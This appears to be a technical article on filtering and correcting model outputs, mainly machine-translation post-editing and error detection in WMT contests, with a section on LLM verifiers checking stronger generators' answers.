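Most filters score each output and flag those that score below a threshold the developer chooses. A looser threshold flags more faulty outputs but also more good ones. At an accuracy of 0.95, loosening the threshold improves the overall result only while the share of faulty outputs flagged (t) rises more than 6.3 times as fast as the share of good outputs flagged (q). This ratio increases with accuracy, so the threshold should be stricter for a better generator.

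### When the filter and the corrector share a mistake

The last row of the table describes a real danger, because the good outputs a filter wrongly flags are not a random sample. Suppose a generator correctly translates the two record-holding nurses as men. A filter that assumes nurses are women will flag the masculine word, and a corrector with the same assumption will almost certainly change it to the feminine *sestry*, even if it leaves most good translations alone.

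Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar mechanism when language models acted as verifiers, checking answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues did not ask the verifiers to correct anything, but a verifier that rejects a correct answer because it believes a wrong one would presumably substitute the wrong one.

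Developers should therefore measure b on good outputs that the filter has flagged, since a random sample of good outputs could make the corrector look much safer than it is. In the example, the filter is worthwhile only if the corrector breaks fewer than 19% of these flagged good outputs. The fix rate can also differ on flagged outputs, and may be higher, because obvious faults are probably easier to flag and to repair.

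Giving the filter a glossary, a test result or the original recording is a more reliable way to avoid shared mistakes than using a different model for each job.

### How well systems locate errors

When error spans are marked, a corrector can be restricted to changing those words, so it can't damage the others. Lavie and colleagues mention this as a way to limit over-correction. But it works only if the marks are in the right places.

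In the 2025 contest on error spans, systems marked the errors in each translation and graded them minor or major. The organisers compared these marks, character by character, with a human annotator's. Precision is the share of the system's marked characters that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the system found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the system and the annotator gave a character different severities, it earned half credit. The main score, micro-F1, pools all the characters for a language pair before calculating these measures.

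The best system, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5% over sixteen language pairs. Google built it by training a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on past annotations. Fourteen of the pairs also had a second human annotation. Lavie and colleagues report an average of 47.5% for this second annotation, but the scores they list for those pairs average 40.0%. The table shows seven of the fourteen pairs.

| Language pair | GemSpanEval precision | GemSpanEval recall | GemSpanEval F1 | Second human F1 |
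|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 35.0% | 35.7% | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 19.2% | 22.2% | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| English–Icelandic | 25.9% | 19.6% | 22.3% | 38.2% |
| Czech–German | 28.9% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| English–Ukrainian | 37.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| English–Chinese | 30.0% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 12.3% |
| English–Japanese | 28.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 12.0% |

The human scores are highest where many translations were bad throughout. Annotators often marked whole Maasai segments as errors, and some systems used the wrong variety of Arabic or the wrong script for Serbian. Without those three pairs and Bhojpuri, where some systems mixed languages, the human average is 27% and GemSpanEval's is 10%.

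The automatic systems were well behind the second human, but the two humans did not agree much either. For Japanese, the best system scored 10.1%, not far below the second human's 12.0%. Because the two annotators marked such different words, some of a system's "false" flags are probably real errors that the first annotator missed or didn't mind.

GemSpanEval's low recall is more worrying for anyone planning to use such a system as a filter. In Ukrainian, Chinese and Japanese, GemSpanEval found 2% to 4% of the characters that annotators had marked.

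### How scoring changes the rankings

The winner changed when the organisers used macro-F1, which scores each translation separately and averages the results. AIP, a system that prompts OpenAI's reasoning models to insert tags around errors, came first with 30.3%, and GemSpanEval scored 13.5%.

In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) explain why the choice of average matters so much. In the test sets they examined, 19% to 77% of translations had no marked errors. A system that marks nothing in such a translation gets a perfect score for it, so macro-averaging rewards systems for missing errors. When Perrella and colleagues deleted some of a system's flags at random, its macro score rose and its micro score fell. Among thirteen systems from the 2025 contest and their own experiments, an AutoLQA system from the translation company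 Phrase ranked first on every macro measure they tried but last on three of the four micro measures.

Scores also depend on the rule for matching spans. If any overlap counts as a match, a system can improve its score by marking longer stretches of text. The organisers count characters instead, which avoids this problem but gives long errors more weight than short ones, even though annotators grade severity without regard to length. Perrella and colleagues recommend giving each error equal weight, awarding partial credit for partial overlap, and micro-averaging. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) follows the advice on micro-averaging but still counts any overlap as a match.

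The gap between machines and people looks smaller under the recommended measure. Perrella and colleagues compared both with a third set of professional annotations on older test sets.

| Test set | First human | Second human | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6% | 41.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 29.9% |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7% | 38.2% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
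| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

Here the models nearly match the humans on two of the four sets. However, the translations came from weaker systems than 2025 systems, and the models may have been trained on some of this public data.

The best error detector by this measure isn't necessarily the best filter. If a corrector acts on every flag, correction does more good than harm only when the detector's precision, the share of its flags that mark real errors, exceeds b/(f + b). That threshold is 25% for the corrector with f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On the two language pairs of 2025 that professionals annotated in most detail, Qwen3 came first, with 17% precision and 31% recall. One version of AIP came sixth, with 37% precision and 12% recall.

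By those figures, for every 100 real errors, Qwen3 would raise about 31 true flags and 150 false ones, and AIP about 12 true and 20 false. The corrector would fix about 9 errors and add 15 with Qwen3's flags, but fix about 4 and add 2 with AIP's. This calculation is rough because partial credit makes precision look lower than the share of useful flags. Still, it suggests that a filter for a weak corrector does better to miss many errors than to raise many false alarms.

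### Detecting translations with no errors

A filter for whole outputs only has to decide whether an output contains an error, not where the error is. WMT added a yes-or-no task of this kind in 2026. Systems see no reference translation and answer "true" for a segment without errors. WMT takes the correct answers from its human annotations, counting a segment as error-free if it scored at least 85 out of 100 and the annotator marked no errors.

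The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "true" and "false" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect system scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

WMT chose MCC because one answer is probably much more common than the other, which makes plain accuracy misleading. The filter in the worked example classifies 93.3% of outputs correctly. A program that called every output error-free would be correct on 95% of them but would find no errors. Its MCC is 0 by convention, while the filter's is 0.45.

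The contest entrants had to deal with uncertainty about the labels. WMT's annotators used a new method in 2026, judging several translations of the same text side by side, and the organisers warned that the threshold of 85 might not suit scores from other sources. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) therefore looked for a prompt whose MCC stayed fairly high over a range of thresholds, even if its peak was slightly below the highest MCC on older data. Their system prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score without reasoning or a list of errors, which keeps it cheap.

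Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built their labels from error spans instead. They used three separate prompts to have GPT-4.1 mini check fluency from the translation alone, accuracy from the source and translation, and consistency of names and terms over the whole document. They labelled a segment error-free if no flagged error remained. The consistency check changed 10.1% of the scores but only 0.7% of the error-free labels. They also had to discard its mildest flags because the model often mistook normal inflection for inconsistency.

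With this design, a single false flag sends a good segment to the corrector. The problem is worse for the 2026 segments, which contain several sentences each. If a system independently wrongly flags each good sentence 5% of the time, it will flag 40% of good ten-sentence segments.

FACET may also penalise unusual wording. Post-edited human translations ranked 1.3 by its scores, averaged over the language pairs they appeared in, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the post-edited texts may be more polished, or that the model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source. If the second explanation is right, a filter like this would send good but free translations to a corrector, which might then make them more literal.

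Both papers predate the official results, so neither gives an accuracy figure for the 2026 task. According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's annotators marked 561,481 error spans in the output of 48 systems and graded about half of them major.

### A filter with measured error rates

*Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) places a "correctness gate" before a more detailed error detector to screen out translations that probably contain no errors. The gate was designed to miss very few faulty translations, and it flagged 93.5% of them for Chinese–English and 95.0% for English–German.

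The gate also raised many false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged about 68% of the good Chinese–English translations and 55% of the good English–German ones, and its overall accuracy was only 52.2% and 64.9%, respectively.

That is tolerable when the next step is another check, which can clear a good translation without changing it. But these gates would be poor filters for a corrector because, although they catch almost every fault, they would also send it more than half of the good outputs to rewrite. With a generator accuracy of 0.95 and the corrector from the worked example, the Chinese–English gate would reduce the loss from 8.0 points to 5.1, and the English–German gate to 3.8.

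A filter might do better with very bad outputs, which matter most when some faults are far more harmful than others. Lavie and colleagues tested this on six language pairs, calling a translation catastrophic if a human had scored it below 10 out of 100. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, so the results overstate how well the systems perform.

| Language pair | Second human | GPT-4.1 | CometKiwi | Baseline that reads only the source |
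|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| English–Serbian | 86% | 74% | 55% | 8% |
| English–Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 58% | 18% |
| English–Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 41% | 26% |
| English–Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| English–Russian | 13% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

The high Arabic scores are unimpressive next to the baseline, which doesn't use the translation. Catastrophic translations were so common in Arabic that flagging nearly everything would have scored well. In Russian, neither the second human nor the models did much better than the baseline.

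Some of these failures don't need an intelligent filter. A few lines of code can tell whether a Serbian translation uses the Cyrillic or the Latin alphabet, probably more reliably than GPT-4.1 can. WMT encouraged entrants in the 2026 task to try such checks, including identifying the language and comparing the lengths of the source and translation. A check like this can have a high t and a q close to zero for the one fault it detects.

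### Checking a stronger language model's answers

For language models, the closest thing to QE is a verifier that reads an answer and accepts or rejects it without seeing the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, answer questions and then check one another's answers. They report the share of wrong answers rejected (t) and the share of right answers accepted (1 − q).

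Stronger generators made errors that were much harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong maths answers, but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to stronger models failing only on harder problems.

They attribute this to weak models making errors that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model may miss a case early and reason consistently after that, so its wrong solution looks correct. In a separate analysis, another language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger generators.

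Verifiers also accepted a slightly larger share of right answers from strong generators, so q fell a little as t dropped sharply. But a lower q can't make up for a very low t. With a generator accuracy of 0.95 and f = 0.3, even with no false alarms, a filter that catches 68% of the faults can add at most 1.0 point, and one that catches 17% can add at most 0.26 points.

The formula therefore needs one more adjustment when a developer replaces the generator. A better model raises a, may lower f, and lowers t. A filter tested on last year's model may miss most of the new model's errors, and the developer would see no sign of this, because the number of flags is expected to fall when the model improves.

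Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. The relationship was strong for problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, stronger verifiers did hardly any better than weaker ones, and accuracy in checking answers levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also used the verifiers to filter several answers to the same question, keeping only those that the verifier accepted. With answers from strong generators, the small Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful a filter as GPT-4o, because GPT-4o helped little there too. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

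These experiments used questions with one right answer and models that are no longer the strongest. They don't show whether dishonest or unsafe answers also become harder to detect as the generator improves. That seems likely for errors that depend on reasoning or specialist knowledge, and less likely for open insults, which look much the same whichever model writes them.

### Letting the stronger model make the repair

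A weak model that finds a fault can mark it and send the output back to the stronger generator instead of fixing it itself. The rates t and q still depend on the weak model, but f and b now depend mostly on the strong one, which should be better at repairs and may recognise a false alarm.

Early work on language models supported this division of labour. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2024) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. Models struggled to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, even when it was unambiguous, but their answers improved when the researchers told them where it was. A small classifier trained on other kinds of task found mistakes better than a large model that was only prompted to look for them. So a model that is weaker overall can be better at finding errors if it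 is trained for that.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the second check lowered q without much loss in t.

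The post-editing baseline in the 2025 correction task had a similar arrangement. Gemma 3 27B corrected drafts using error marks from a much smaller model, xCOMET-XL, which has 3.5 billion parameters. The average quality score did not change, and poor marks may be one reason. xCOMET-XL's micro-F1 in the error-span contest was only 12.1%, even with reference translations. Phrase's best system ignored the organisers' marks and did slightly better than the baseline, but it also used a different model. Giving Gemma the same drafts with errors marked by people would show more clearly how much of the problem lay in the marks.

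Work on specialised vocabulary also suggests that finding is the harder step. The findings paper from WMT's 2026 terminology contest is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the programme reproduced by Machine Translate.

Knowing where the errors are isn't always enough, however. A flag can't supply a fact that the reviser never learned, and a strong reviser may accept a false flag too readily. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 similarly dropped correct answers after seeing a weaker model's solutions.

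One safeguard is to treat each flag as a possible error and let the reviser return the output unchanged. Another is to test the flag by attempting the repair. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier system, MQM-APE, that uses automatic post-editing to discard flagged errors that have no effect on quality. This test depends on judging quality accurately, so a failed program test or a glossary entry is more useful to the reviser than a weak model's opinion that something is wrong.

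## Preventing unnecessary changes

A filter decides which outputs reach the corrector, but most of the words in a faulty output are usually right, and the corrector must leave them alone. Over-correction is changing text that needed no change. Suppose the German source is *Der Laden ist montags geschlossen* and the draft correctly reads "The shop is closed on Mondays." The table shows three needless edits and the TER each would get if a professional had left the draft unchanged.

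| Kind of change | Edited sentence | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | The shop does not open on Mondays. | 43% |
| Change of preference | The store is closed on Mondays. | 14% |
| New error | The shop is closed on Monday. | 14% |

A paraphrase swaps one good wording for another. A change of preference suits someone's taste or house style, and the client may have asked for it, for example by requesting American English. Only the change to "Monday" raises the break rate, because readers will think the shop is closing for a single day. TER penalises the paraphrase three times as heavily as the error, so an edit rate measures how much a corrector changed but not how much harm it did.

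Harmless changes still carry a risk, since every extra edit is another chance to make a mistake.

### Unnecessary changes by people

de Almeida (2013), in *Translating the post-editor*, had 18 people correct machine-translated software documentation in French or Brazilian Portuguese, and classified every change they made or should have made. A change was essential if the sentence would otherwise have been ungrammatical or inaccurate, and preferential if the sentence was already fine.

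| | French (8 editors) | Portuguese (10 editors) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential changes made | 993 | 1,657 | 2,650 |
| Preferential changes | 409 | 404 | 813 |
| Essential changes missed | 178 | 392 | 570 |
| Errors introduced | 70 | 137 | 207 |

The editors made 82% of the changes the text needed. They also made about one preferential change for every three essential ones, and introduced one error for every 13. Experience as a translator, which ranged from none to 30 years, did not clearly predict how well they did.

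Editors who avoid unnecessary changes may also miss necessary ones. The Portuguese editor who made the fewest preferential changes (9) missed 60 essential ones, more than anyone else. The one who made the most (64) missed only 14. The French editors showed no such pattern, so this may be chance.

In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) asked five translation students to correct a short Finnish machine translation of a BBC text. They told the students to keep as much of the machine output as possible and to change sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. The students edited 679 words.

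| | Necessary | Unnecessary | Partly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result correct | 377 | 235 | 8 |
| Result wrong | 20 | 36 | 3 |

Despite the instructions, 40% of the edits were unnecessary. Most of these did no harm, but 13% made correct text wrong, accounting for 36 of the 59 faulty edits. Deletions were a particular problem, and some removed information the reader needed. The numbers are small and come from students, and Koponen and Salmi counted edits by word, so one decision about grammar could count as several edits.

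Revisers make preferential changes to human translations too. Nitzke and Gros call such changes "over-editing" and discuss them in both revision and post-editing, in a chapter of Koponen, Mossop and colleagues' *Translation Revision and Post-editing*.

### Why programs over-correct

One cause is the training data. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, point out that the artificial examples used to train APE systems greatly outnumber the real ones and contain more edits than necessary. For the sentence about the two nurses, a human post-edit would teach a corrector to make four edits, while the independent translation would teach it to make seven.

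Training a model on better edits only partly prevents unnecessary changes. Kocmi and colleagues trained Cohere's translation model only on revisions that an automatic judge scored much higher than the draft. This removes most damaging edits from the post-editing data, but also every draft that needed no correction, so the model can't learn from these examples when to leave a text alone.

The Cohere model also has an optional mode in which it drafts a translation, marks the errors and repairs them. This mode raised its translation score from 83.6 to 84.4, but the share of required glossary terms in its output fell from 89.7% to 87.9%. Some of the edits may have replaced terms that were already correct.

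Another cause is that most correctors rewrite the whole text, including the parts that should stay the same. Suppose a corrector copies each word correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. A good 20-word sentence then stays unchanged 82% of the time, and a good 200-word answer 13% of the time. This is why Aligner's developers trained it to copy before they trained it to correct.

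Prompts can also imply that the draft contains an error. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) told LLMs to improve draft translations and output only the "corrected" sentence. The only example in the prompt was a Spanish draft that mistranslated the English "cat" as "dog". The prompt did not include the option of returning a good draft unchanged.

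Showing a model an example translation without errors doesn't always stop it from listing too many errors in other translations. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) included such an example when asking models to list translation errors, but a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters still listed an average of 9.5 per Czech–German segment. The researchers discarded half of these because the quoted words did not appear in the translation or the error was a duplicate. The same check removed only 7% of the errors listed by Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model.

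### Are most LLM edits paraphrases?

Kim and Kim conclude from an experiment on English–Korean translation that models make unnecessary changes when post-editing. The models edited heavily, but COMET scores changed little, which suggests that the meaning stayed the same. Measured against the draft, GPT-4o mini's output had a TER of 24 and Llama 3 8B's had a TER of 48. These figures rose to 29 and 96 when the prompt also included the whole document.

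This evidence is indirect, because COMET can miss serious damage. With the document in its prompt, one model expanded the heading "A final push for female equality" into two sentences about the World Bank, using material from elsewhere in the document. Such outputs still scored around 0.78. Some of the apparent paraphrases may therefore have been errors, especially those by Llama 3 8B. That model does not officially support Korean and is the study's closest example of a weaker corrector.

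Other paraphrases probably made the text better to read, even if accuracy didn't require them. Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 segments and gave GPT-4o mini's sentence-by-sentence edits an average rank of 2.4, compared with 4.5 for the unedited drafts.

### Telling the corrector how much to change

A better prompt is the easiest remedy to try. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek et al., 2025) compared several prompts for OpenAI's reasoning models on development data, measuring the gain as the change in a COMET score that uses no reference translation.

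| Instruction | TER against the draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only errors, with no preferential edits | 25.2 | +0.026 |
| Improve accuracy with as few edits as possible | 15.2 | +0.024 |
| Improve fluency with as few edits as possible | 37.1 | +0.050 |
| The same, working in steps | 28.3 | +0.043 |

A prompt that forbade preferential edits still led to about 25 edits per 100 words. Asking for accuracy with few edits led to far fewer edits and almost the same gain. The steps in the last prompt were to find the faults, consider several corrections, and choose one that sounded natural and changed little. These steps cut the number of edits by about a quarter.

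In the official 2025 results, the step-by-step system gained almost nothing. But when an annotator did a blind comparison of 50 of Phrase's edited Czech translations with the drafts, they preferred the edit in 31 cases and the draft in 9. This was one person's opinion, and Hrabal and colleagues had left out translations with very few edits. Still, the result suggests that the official score didn't reflect some improvements in style.

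In *Effort-Aware Neural Automatic Post-Editing*, Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi (2019) trained their model with an effort token, a label for the amount of editing needed, in front of each source sentence and its draft. The label was "no post-edit" if the human editor had changed nothing, "light" if the TER was below 40, and "heavy" if it was above 40.

A new draft has no human edit to measure, so the system has to predict the label. Tebbifakhr and colleagues tried doing this with a text classifier and with a search for the most similar training example. The table gives TER (lower is better) on their development data.

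| Version | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 15.08 | 13.12 |
| Corrector without tokens | 14.65 | 14.92 |
| Corrector with true tokens | 14.38 | 14.77 |
| Tokens predicted by the classifier | 15.54 | 15.72 |
| Tokens from the most similar example | 15.31 | 15.07 |

True tokens helped a little, but predicted tokens gave worse results than using none. Training the corrector with 30% of the tokens deliberately wrong made it less sensitive to bad predictions, but the results were still worse than without tokens. The team therefore left the tokens out of its main entry in the 2019 contest.

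In the Russian column, the corrector made the drafts worse even with true tokens, although "no post-edit" was the most common label in the Russian training data. The token was only a hint, and the corrector still wrote every sentence again. If a developer trusts a "no post-edit" label, it is safer to skip the corrector and return the draft.

### Protecting the words that seem right

Deoghare and colleagues used a stricter method that makes the corrector keep parts of the draft. A word-level quality estimation system first tags each word as OK or BAD. Each run of OK words then becomes a phrase that the output must contain.

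The corrector builds its output one token at a time and keeps several unfinished versions, grouped by how much of the required text they already include. At each step, it can write freely or begin one of the missing required phrases. The final output must contain all the required phrases.

The table compares this with other ways of generating text from the same corrector. Beam search, the usual method, keeps the few most probable unfinished versions at each step. Top-k sampling draws each token at random from the k most probable ones. The soft penalty discourages words that appear in neither the source nor the draft.

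| Method | English–German | English–Hindi | English–Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Beam search | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Top-k sampling | 18.43 | 19.46 | 18.18 |
| Soft penalty | 18.38 | 19.41 | 18.16 |
| Required phrases | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| Required phrases, true tags | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

Decoding with required phrases improved on beam search by 0.65, 1.86 and 1.44 TER points, which Deoghare and colleagues attribute to less over-correction. But top-k sampling, which uses no information about which words are right, achieved most of the improvement for German and Marathi and did slightly better for Hindi. The researchers chose the best k for each language pair by trial, which may exaggerate the benefit of top-k sampling. Even so, the QE tags may account for only a small part of the gain.

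The method also preserves any error that the QE system tags as OK. If a corrector could change only the text that the best system in the 2025 error-span contest marked, it would damage very little correct text, but it would also fix very few errors in languages such as Ukrainian.

Restricting changes to words tagged BAD can also make a grammatical correction impossible. In the Czech sentence about the nurses, a QE system might tag only *sestry*. The corrector would then have to keep the feminine words *Tyto dvě nové* and could not write a grammatical sentence about two men.

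### Filling in only the flagged words

Padmanabhan (2025), in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*, went further and replaced suspected errors with blanks. How many depended on the draft's automatic quality score, on a scale where 1 is best:

- At 0.90 or above, the draft stayed as it was.
- Between 0.50 and 0.90, the system blanked out only the more serious errors, or the minor ones if there were no others.
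- At 0.50 or below, it blanked out every marked error.

Tower+ 9B, an LLM trained for translation, then filled in the blanks. Its input was the source, the original draft and a list of the removed words.

This system came last in the 2025 correction task. The organisers' edit rates imply heavy rewriting, which is hard to reconcile with Padmanabhan's BLEU scores of about 92 for Czech, Russian and Ukrainian. Scores that high make sense only if they compare the output with the draft, in which case most of the text stayed the same and small edits made the translations worse.

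The prompt probably made false error marks more harmful, because it forbade the model to use any of the removed words. If a correct word was marked as an error, the model could not put it back. Hrabal and colleagues had found the same kind of marks too noisy to use.

Padmanabhan also describes formatting failures, such as a stray placeholder and the words "Corrected words" appearing in a translation. Larger models had written many of the drafts, which probably also contributed to the poor result. Still, in one example the method improved a Czech translation by DeepSeek-V3 that had three major errors and one minor one.

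### Comparing the edit with the original

A pipeline can also check an edit after the corrector has made it. A selector, often a QE system, compares the edited output with the original and keeps the better one. Let s be the share of repairs that the selector accepts, and w the share of damaging edits that it accepts. Then

gain = (1 − a)fs − abw,

so a selector's s/w has to pass the same threshold as a filter's t/q. If a pipeline has both, and their mistakes are independent, the two ratios multiply. In the earlier example, with a generator accuracy of 0.95, the filter and corrector together fixed 90 outputs in 10,000 and broke 48. A selector that accepts 80% of the repairs and 10% of the damaging edits would leave 72 fixed and 5 broken, raising the gain from 0.4 points to 0.7.

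A selector may have an easier task than a filter because it has two versions to compare, which helped the LLMs that Wu and colleagues tested. According to Padmanabhan, the team that used xTower in 2024 also had a selector. The selector may have helped the team avoid a loss on the Tamil drafts, but confirming this would require a result without the selector.

The selector may make some of the same mistakes as the corrector, though. A selector that assumes nurses are women would approve a change to *sestry* for the same reason that the corrector made it. One that favours fluent text would have accepted the German forum editor's "That's what I thought, at least", which read well but had lost the meaning. Requiring the edit to win by a clear margin would keep the original in close cases, but it wouldn't stop a bad edit that the selector strongly prefers.

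Checking a weak model against itself also helps little. Guttmann and colleagues had small models list errors, suggest a correction for each and write a full post-edit in a single response. They then discarded any error whose suggested correction was missing from the model's own post-edit. This brought little improvement, and they concluded that the check works only if the model is a very good post-editor.

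### When to replace the whole output

Padmanabhan's other system won the 2025 task without editing the draft. Six LLMs with at most 9 billion parameters translated the source from scratch, each into the languages it supported. The system then used CometKiwi to select the best candidate from these translations and the original draft.

Some of the gain may reflect biases in automatic metrics, because the contest scored the translations with a metric from the same COMET family as the selector, and Padmanabhan had no human ratings to check the scores against. But the selector was fairly conservative and kept the original for 2,829 of the 6,000 segments.

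Replacing the whole output is safer than correcting part of it when the parts depend on one another. Changing only *sestry* to the masculine *zdravotníci* would leave three feminine words in front of it, whereas a new translation can make all four agree. The same would apply, by inference from the translation case, to a language model's calculation in which an early wrong figure affects every later step. Correcting only that figure would make the answer contradict itself.

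Replacement also makes sense when little of the draft is worth keeping. Tebbifakhr and colleagues set the limit for "heavy" editing at a TER of 40 because earlier research had found that people tend to rewrite a translation from scratch above that level. Replacement also doesn't rely on error marks, so it is attractive when the marks are poor. For a good draft with one error, a patch is usually better, since a complete replacement could introduce new errors anywhere.

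A weaker corrector usually can't just replace the generator's answers, because the results would be only as accurate as the corrector itself. In the earlier example, the generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the corrector answers 700 correctly, and their errors are independent. Replacement would improve accuracy only if a selector accepted the corrector's 70 improvements at more than 3.9 times the rate at which it accepted the 270 errors the corrector would introduce.

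Padmanabhan's result does not show that a weaker model can do this. Tower+ 9B supplied 2,836 of the chosen translations. It was smaller than many of the generators, but Padmanabhan reports that its own translations were slightly better than the drafts. The other five models were less effective and together supplied under 6% of the final translations. Tri-7B, which Padmanabhan had picked for its training in Japanese, supplied none.

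The main exception is an output that is easy to replace with an acceptable one. For example, a weak model can replace instructions for making a weapon with a polite refusal, which can even be a fixed piece of text. The model doesn't need to be able to write the original answer, but it does need a reliable way to recognise when a refusal is better. Every harmless answer that it replaces with a refusal still counts towards the break rate.

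## Editors who accept the generator's mistakes

Editors also fail through deference, which is leaving an error in place because the generator's text seems trustworthy or reads well. Deference lowers the fix rate, f, whereas over-correction raises the break rate, b. An editor who defers completely changes nothing and gets the do-nothing score, so deference can't by itself make an output worse. But it makes the editing pointless, and people may rely on the text more because they think someone has checked it.

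An editor can make a needless change and miss a real error in the same sentence. In the Czech translation about the record-holding nurses, an editor might needlessly replace *sdílejí* ("share") with *společně drží* ("jointly hold") but leave the only real error, *sestry*, unchanged.

*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared how people and LLMs post-edit drafts by human translators. People changed 52.2% of the segments, while the LLMs changed 87% to 99%. The LLMs were more likely to rewrite free translations than overly literal ones, and people leaned slightly the other way. The correlations between literalness and editing were weak (−0.10 for one Qwen model and +0.03 for people), but a high edit rate doesn't mean that an editor is finding the errors.

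An editor can leave an error in place because the draft anchors the editor's wording, the error reads well, the editor trusts the draft's source, or time is short. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

### The pull of the draft

*StalePO* (2026) measured anchoring in 24,220 English–Hindi segments. It compared each human post-edit with the older neural draft the editor started from and with a translation by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. The post-edits had an average edit rate of 43% against the old draft and 52% against the newer translation. They were closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the newer translation in 23.7%.

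Some of this closeness is intended, since post-editors are supposed to keep the words that are right. The figures therefore show that a draft shapes the final wording, but not that it makes editors miss errors. Researchers would have to find out what each editor would have written without the draft to show that. Few translation studies do this, though recent experiments on language models do.

### Errors that read well

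In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), Yamada had 28 Japanese students of English correct Google's neural translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In an earlier experiment, 43 similar students had corrected Google's statistical translation of the same passage.

| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
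| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

One sentence contained 38% of the errors students left in the neural draft. In the English source, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", meaning that he looked to that company for help. In the Japanese draft, he had moved to NeXT. The translation sounded natural, and students edited it less than the average sentence.

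Another sentence contained 14% of the remaining errors. The draft turned "credited" as an executive producer into "became a member". Students edited this sentence more than the average sentence, but some changed the verb to "invested money", which was also wrong. They had noticed the problem but couldn't fix it, which is a different failure from deferring to the draft.

The lower correction rate doesn't prove that fluent text made the students less careful. The same two sentences had caused the most trouble in the statistical draft. The neural system avoided many of the easy errors, so the share corrected would have fallen even if the students were just as attentive. Yamada also suspects that the students' English was too weak for these sentences, and in his conclusion he calls the difference in correction rates not significant. The neural draft still led to better final texts, with fewer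 than half as many major errors.

### Trust in the source

If trust causes deference, editors should treat a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Daems and Macken (2020) tested this by misleading professional translators. Some revised a "human" translation that actually came from a machine, and others post-edited a "machine" translation that a person had written. *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* (Li and Daems, 2025) reports that the translators changed the machine's text most when they thought it was human, and that this produced the largest improvement in quality. They also did better on the human translations when they thought a machine had written them.

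Neither trust in people nor the name of the task explains all the results. If people simply trusted other people more than machines, they would edit any text less thoroughly when they thought a person had written it, which fits the results for the human translations but not for the machine translations. The word "post-editing" may suggest keeping as much of the draft as possible, and "revision" a thorough check, but that would explain only the results for the machine translations.

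Li and Daems then ran a test with 16 Chinese students. Each student edited one human and one machine translation into English and guessed which was which. Every translation contained eight errors, weighted by severity. To score a student, Li and Daems subtracted the weight of the errors the student introduced from the weight of the errors the student fixed, then divided the result by the total weight.

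| Translation | Thought it was human | Thought it was machine |
|---|---|---|
| News, by machine | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7) |
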